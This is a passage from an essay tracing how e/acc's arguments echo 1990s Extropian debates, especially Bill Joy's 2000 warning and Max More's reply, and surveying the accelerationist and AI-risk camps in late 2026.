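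The AI risk movement matters even less to Andreessen's list of enemies, which would be only slightly shorter without it. He says a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology has gone on for six decades under various names, of which he gives twelve. "Existential risk" comes first, but Bostrom brought that term into use only in 2002. Most of the others, such as "sustainability", "stakeholder capitalism" and "the limits of growth", come from environmentalism and business ethics. "Tech ethics" is the field of people like Timnit Gebru, who dislikes the AI risk movement as much as Andreessen does. He also names bureaucracy, monopolies, speech control, the ivory tower, Thomas More's *Utopia* and Nietzsche's "Last Man", a contented creature who has stopped striving.

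He also says the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace the principle to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s.

The third premise is true of how e/acc began and whom it mocks. It is only partly true of the *Notes* and hardly applies to the manifesto that made the movement famous.

### Environmentalists, Luddites and Virginia Postrel

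Earlier optimists had organised opponents too. In the 1996 Extropian principles, More attacked an "apocalyptic environmentalism" that "hallucinates catastrophe" and tries to "strangle our continued evolution". An e/acc supporter could say the same of the AI risk movement today. The environmental movement was far bigger than the AI risk movement has ever been. Greenpeace alone had several million supporters in the early 1990s, and environmentalists had already helped win bans on DDT and CFCs.

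The neo-Luddites were a much smaller group. Kirkpatrick Sale, who lost the bet with Kevin Kelly, smashed computers on stage, and the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, killed three people with bombs over 17 years. Andreessen said in the 2023 conversation that he had been an obvious target as a well-known young technologist, and that he had not opened physical mail since. He and bayeslord worried that fear of AI would produce another Kaczynski, because someone who expects the end of the world might do anything. They may be right, and that is a reason to state the fear carefully, but it does not make the fear false.

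In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the journalist Virginia Postrel, one of Andreessen's "patron saints", gave the optimists a general theory of their opponents. The book begins with the first 1995 episode of the television debate *Crossfire*. The anti-technology activist Jeremy Rifkin represented the left and the conservative Pat Buchanan the right, but they spent the programme agreeing. Both feared the new economy and wanted the government to bring back secure jobs.

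She concluded that the division between left and right was giving way to one between "dynamism" and "stasis". Dynamists accept an open future that people discover by trial and error. Stasists are either reactionaries, who want stability and would restore a real or imagined past, or technocrats, who want control and accept change as long as someone competent directs it.

Verdon makes almost the same claim as Postrel. He told his followers that "the previous culture war was between left and right" and that the choice is now between acceleration and degrowth. The New Atlantis reports an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. Andreessen at least knew Postrel's name, but nothing shows that Verdon had read her.

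Yudkowsky does not fit well into Postrel's scheme. He is not a reactionary, since he would welcome minds better than ours. He looks more like a technocrat because he wants governments to stop the largest training runs, but Postrel's technocrats think experts know enough to plan the future, and he objects that no expert knows how to control a superintelligent machine. Postrel argues that people should be free to experiment because they know so little. Yudkowsky also starts from human ignorance, but concludes that they should not experiment with superintelligence.

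### Bill Joy in the hotel bar

The closest thing to today's AI risk movement that the Extropians met from outside was a single essay, and *Wired* published it. In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist, ran into Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at one of George Gilder's conferences. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and a passage on how people might drift into depending on machines alarmed him. He turned the page and found that Kaczynski had written it. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, set out his fears at length. His argument runs as follows:

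1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but a replicator can spread.
2. Nuclear weapons took rare materials and large plants. These technologies may take only knowledge, so a small group could cause a catastrophe.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, so governments can't keep them inside secret laboratories.
4. Shields against them would be about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.
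5. People should therefore give up the most dangerous lines of research, and inspectors should check that they have.

Joy took some of his most frightening material from the optimists. He quoted Hans Moravec, the Extropians' keynote speaker, on what would happen in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people couldn't afford the necessities of life and were "squeezed out of existence". But Moravec thought taxes could keep people comfortable, perhaps for a long while.

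Moravec's forecast is a serious problem for Andreessen, who writes that comparative advantage guarantees plenty of jobs whatever machines can do. Comparative advantage means that even someone who is worse at everything still has something worth trading, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum price for it. If a machine can do a day's work for one dollar of electricity, nobody will pay a person much more than a dollar for it, which is too little to live on. Verdon and bayeslord can accept the forecast more easily, because they never promised that the future would belong to human beings.

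Joy called for "relinquishment", citing America's decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 convention that followed. It was a poor example, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy did expect verification to be hard, and thought it would need inspections on "an unprecedented scale".

Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, so critics could hardly call him ignorant of computers. A reply in the essay collection *The Invisible Future* calls him "clearly no Luddite" and groups him with Einstein and Oppenheimer, who had also warned about a technology they understood. But he had no institute or funders behind him. He raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and complained that others who knew the dangers were "strangely silent". The same year, Yudkowsky, who had not yet changed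 his mind, founded an institute to bring superhuman AI closer. Joy joined a venture capital firm in 2005.

### The Extropian reply

Max More answered Joy within weeks in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work, because six billion people would never agree to it and governments had failed to contain even nuclear weapons. He also argued that it was wrong, because billions of people were ill or hungry and the technologies might help them. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity, and said that holding back would make us complicit in it.

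More concluded that restraint would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the worst ones, so it was "imperative to accelerate the development of advanced technologies in open societies". E/acc gave the same advice 22 years later. Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is a form of murder is a harsher version of More's second objection. More also quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra against cautious people who ask how humanity can be preserved, and Andreessen took his "Last Man" from the same book.

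The argument depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 careful developers and one reckless one, who has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A ban stops only the careful developers, and the reckless one's chance rises to 20 per cent because nobody is building defences. If each careful developer has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a disaster by accident, the ban raises the total risk from about 11 per cent to 20 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the ban lowers the total from about 67 per cent to 20 per cent. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the careful developers are. More thought the worst danger lay with other people. Many in the AI risk movement think careful laboratories could cause the disaster too, because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent machine safe.

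More also refused to make survival the highest value. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he wrote, it might still not be the most ethical choice, because he valued knowledge and growth too. A person can reasonably take that view of their own life, but it is harder to justify as a policy for six billion people, most of whom would probably have put survival first.

His tone was angrier than his conclusions. He granted that AI might escape its makers' control, asked for more thought about how to limit it, and ended by urging readers to check "our flight equipment" before take-off. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) likewise held that the technologies were inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

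### Safety rules for machines that did not exist

Some of the optimists had been writing such guidelines before Joy's essay appeared. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had started to prepare society for nanotechnology, helped organise a weekend workshop in Monterey, California. The participants included Drexler, Mark Miller and Greg Burch, all of whom had taken part in the Extropians' forecasting. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version of the guidelines in June 2000.

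The group wanted to ensure that no artificial replicator could survive in the wild. Designers could make each device depend on a radio signal or an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, or give it an expiry date. If a device carried its own blueprint, designers should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would turn all of it into nonsense. The group also discouraged mutation outside sealed laboratories and evolution inside a self-replicating system. Verdon and bayeslord would have to object, since they believe that suppressing variation suppresses progress.

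The Foresight Institute preferred self-regulation to law and endorsed no treaty. It argued that a ban that worked 99.99 per cent of the time would hand the technology to the remaining 0.01 per cent. More makes the same argument. But the Institute also anticipated a legally enforceable version of its guidelines, perhaps with random inspections and stiff penalties. Joy came to a discussion of the draft in May 2000, and his suggestions led to a proposal that developers be required to carry insurance, so he and the optimists could apparently work together.

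It was easier for them because nobody had built a self-replicating nanomachine, and nobody has since, so the rules delayed no company's work. Rules for AI would bind firms that have customers and investors, so the argument about them is more bitter.

### What is different about these opponents

The second premise is wrong as stated, because earlier techno-optimists faced organised opponents and one of them responded to a serious warning about AI. A narrower version of the premise is still defensible.

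| | Organised? | Expected machines to surpass people? | Wanted a posthuman future? | Built the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists, 1990s | Yes, on a large scale | Seldom discussed it | No | No |
| Neo-Luddites, 1990s | Barely | Some feared it | No | No |
| Joy, 2000 | No | Yes | No | He feared that he was helping to |
| AI risk movement, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Many did | Some of its allies ran the leading laboratories |

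Only the people in the last row were organised, believed in intelligent machines and often wanted the same distant future as their critics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came from the Extropians' own mailing list. The Extropians and Greenpeace disagreed about what a good future would look like, but Verdon and Yudkowsky could both describe one in which intelligent machines spread among the stars. They disagree about how fast to go, who should be in control and how likely everyone is to die on the way. They also move in the same circles, and Verdon mentioned parties where e/acc supporters and effective altruists got on happily.

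It is also unusual for technologists to lead the worrying about their own technology. The New Atlantis cites the historian Carlota Perez, who describes past technological revolutions in which the people who built a technology advocated for it and doubts came later, from outsiders. E/acc's founders were partly reacting to the worry among technologists. They thought their colleagues had lost their nerve, and Bankman-Fried's donations made this look planned.

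The founders are less hostile to safety work than their jokes suggest. Bayeslord insisted that e/acc supported alignment research, which he called "reliability engineering", and said he wanted only the "apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". But AI risk researchers would say that engineers make things reliable by testing them until they fail, and that people might not get to run another test after a superintelligent machine fails.

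The organised AI risk movement is therefore the new element, as e/acc's opponent. E/acc largely repeats the replies Max More gave Bill Joy in 2000, but leaves out most of More's safeguards.

### Five other candidates

| Candidate | Nearest precedent | What remains new |
|---|---|---|
| An appeal to thermodynamics | Alfred Lotka's theory of evolution, 1922 | A more recent theorem, and a movement that starts from it |
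| Anonymous jokes and memes | Cypherpunk pseudonyms, Futurist provocations | Speed and reach |
| Alliance with the state and the military | Newt Gingrich's circle in the 1990s | Sympathisers with direct influence on AI policy |
| The capital involved | The dot-com and telecoms boom | The amount |
| AI systems that already exist | None | Almost all of it |

Lotka, an American scientist, argued that where energy is going unused, natural selection favours organisms that capture more of it, so the total flow of energy through living things tends to grow. Apart from the fluctuation theorem, the *Notes* make much the same argument a century later. The Extropians had Prigogine on their reading list but did not build on his work, so putting physics first is a real change. It may not matter much to the followers, because the movement's best-known text, by Andreessen, uses no physics.

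Anonymity has obvious precedents, since the cypherpunks used pseudonyms that protected them far better than a Twitter handle does. The style has an older model in the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, another of Andreessen's patron saints, who launched Futurism in 1909 with a manifesto on the front page of *Le Figaro* praising speed, machines and war. Marinetti demanded that poetry be a violent assault on unknown forces, and Andreessen, who adapts several lines of the manifesto, demands the same of technology. Marinetti later supported Mussolini. Borrowing from him doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, but the manifesto shows that people were using outrage to advertise acceleration long before the internet. The e/acc founders weren't sure they had the better memes. Amjad Masad told them that killer AI was a far more potent idea, and that e/acc was "still kind of a nerdy thing".

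Closeness to the state looks like a better candidate if e/acc is compared with Timothy May, who wanted nothing to do with the state. But Gilder wrote the "Magna Carta" with a former science adviser to Ronald Reagan, among others, and e/acc's allies have built similar ties to government on a larger scale. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". However, many people in Washington wanted to beat China before they had heard of e/acc, and they would probably have taken the same line without it.

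The sums of money involved are certainly new. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, reports that SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, with the promise of superhuman AI as a major part of its pitch, and that the company is worth more than $2 trillion. E/acc didn't raise this money, but its demand for freedom from regulators now protects some of the largest investments in the world. Hardly anyone stood to profit when an Extropian made a similar demand in 1990.

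The existence of capable AI is the strongest of the five candidates. When More replied to Joy, he could still remark that AI seemed to recede with each advance, and no test could settle their argument. Now anyone can watch an AI system behave well or badly. Delay also does more harm now, because it can keep a working tool from people who need it. But evidence alone does not settle the dispute. Masad described how the AI in Replit, his company's programming tool, failed to fix a user's program and then asked for a screenshot, though nobody had programmed it to ask for one. Masad was delighted, the user was unnerved, and a few magazines reported that a machine was getting out of hand.

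This candidate is a fact about the world, and it is as new for the doomers as it is for e/acc. It explains why an old argument became urgent in 2023, but it doesn't distinguish e/acc's ideas from anyone else's.

### The sides in late 2026

The American government has begun to attack effective altruism, e/acc's favourite target. Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026) describes a post of 16 September 2026 from an account linked to the Department of War, which showed President Trump with a raised fist over the Pentagon and promised that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Four years earlier, few people outside universities and the technology industry would have known what that meant. Yet 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* mocks some accelerationists for helping to elect a president who then slowed AI down. An administration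 can despise effective altruists and still slow AI down for its own reasons, and this one had already, at various times, blocked chip sales, licensed them and taken a share of them.

The laboratories have also begun to slow themselves down. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay, though small, is awkward for e/acc, which wants companies to be free and to go fast, because Amodei used that freedom to go slower.

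Vitalik Buterin had already objected to the idea of two camps a month after Andreessen's manifesto. *My techno-optimism* (2023) contains three pictures of humanity on a path. In the anti-technology view, safety lies behind and dystopia ahead. In the accelerationist view, danger lies behind and utopia ahead. In Buterin's own view, danger lies behind and several paths lie ahead, some good and some bad. He argued that direction therefore matters as well as speed, and that pursuing profit will not automatically lead to the right path. He thanked Krishnan and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who were on opposite sides, for their comments.

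Unlike all of them, Maréchal considers superhuman AI speculative hype resting on cult-like beliefs, and asks why the economy and democracy should depend on it. Her doubts about what AI can do look weaker now that it is proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. She also complains that people treat enormous changes as settled and believe they can only adapt. That complaint applies to accelerationists and some doomers, however capable AI becomes.

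People still divide fairly well into two camps on whether governments should restrict the most powerful models, but not on how fast AI should advance or who should decide. A government can speed AI up with military contracts, and a company can slow it down without being told to. Verdon and Soares both signed November's statement against Anthropic, although Verdon would leave the decision to many competitors and Soares wants nobody to build superhuman AI yet.
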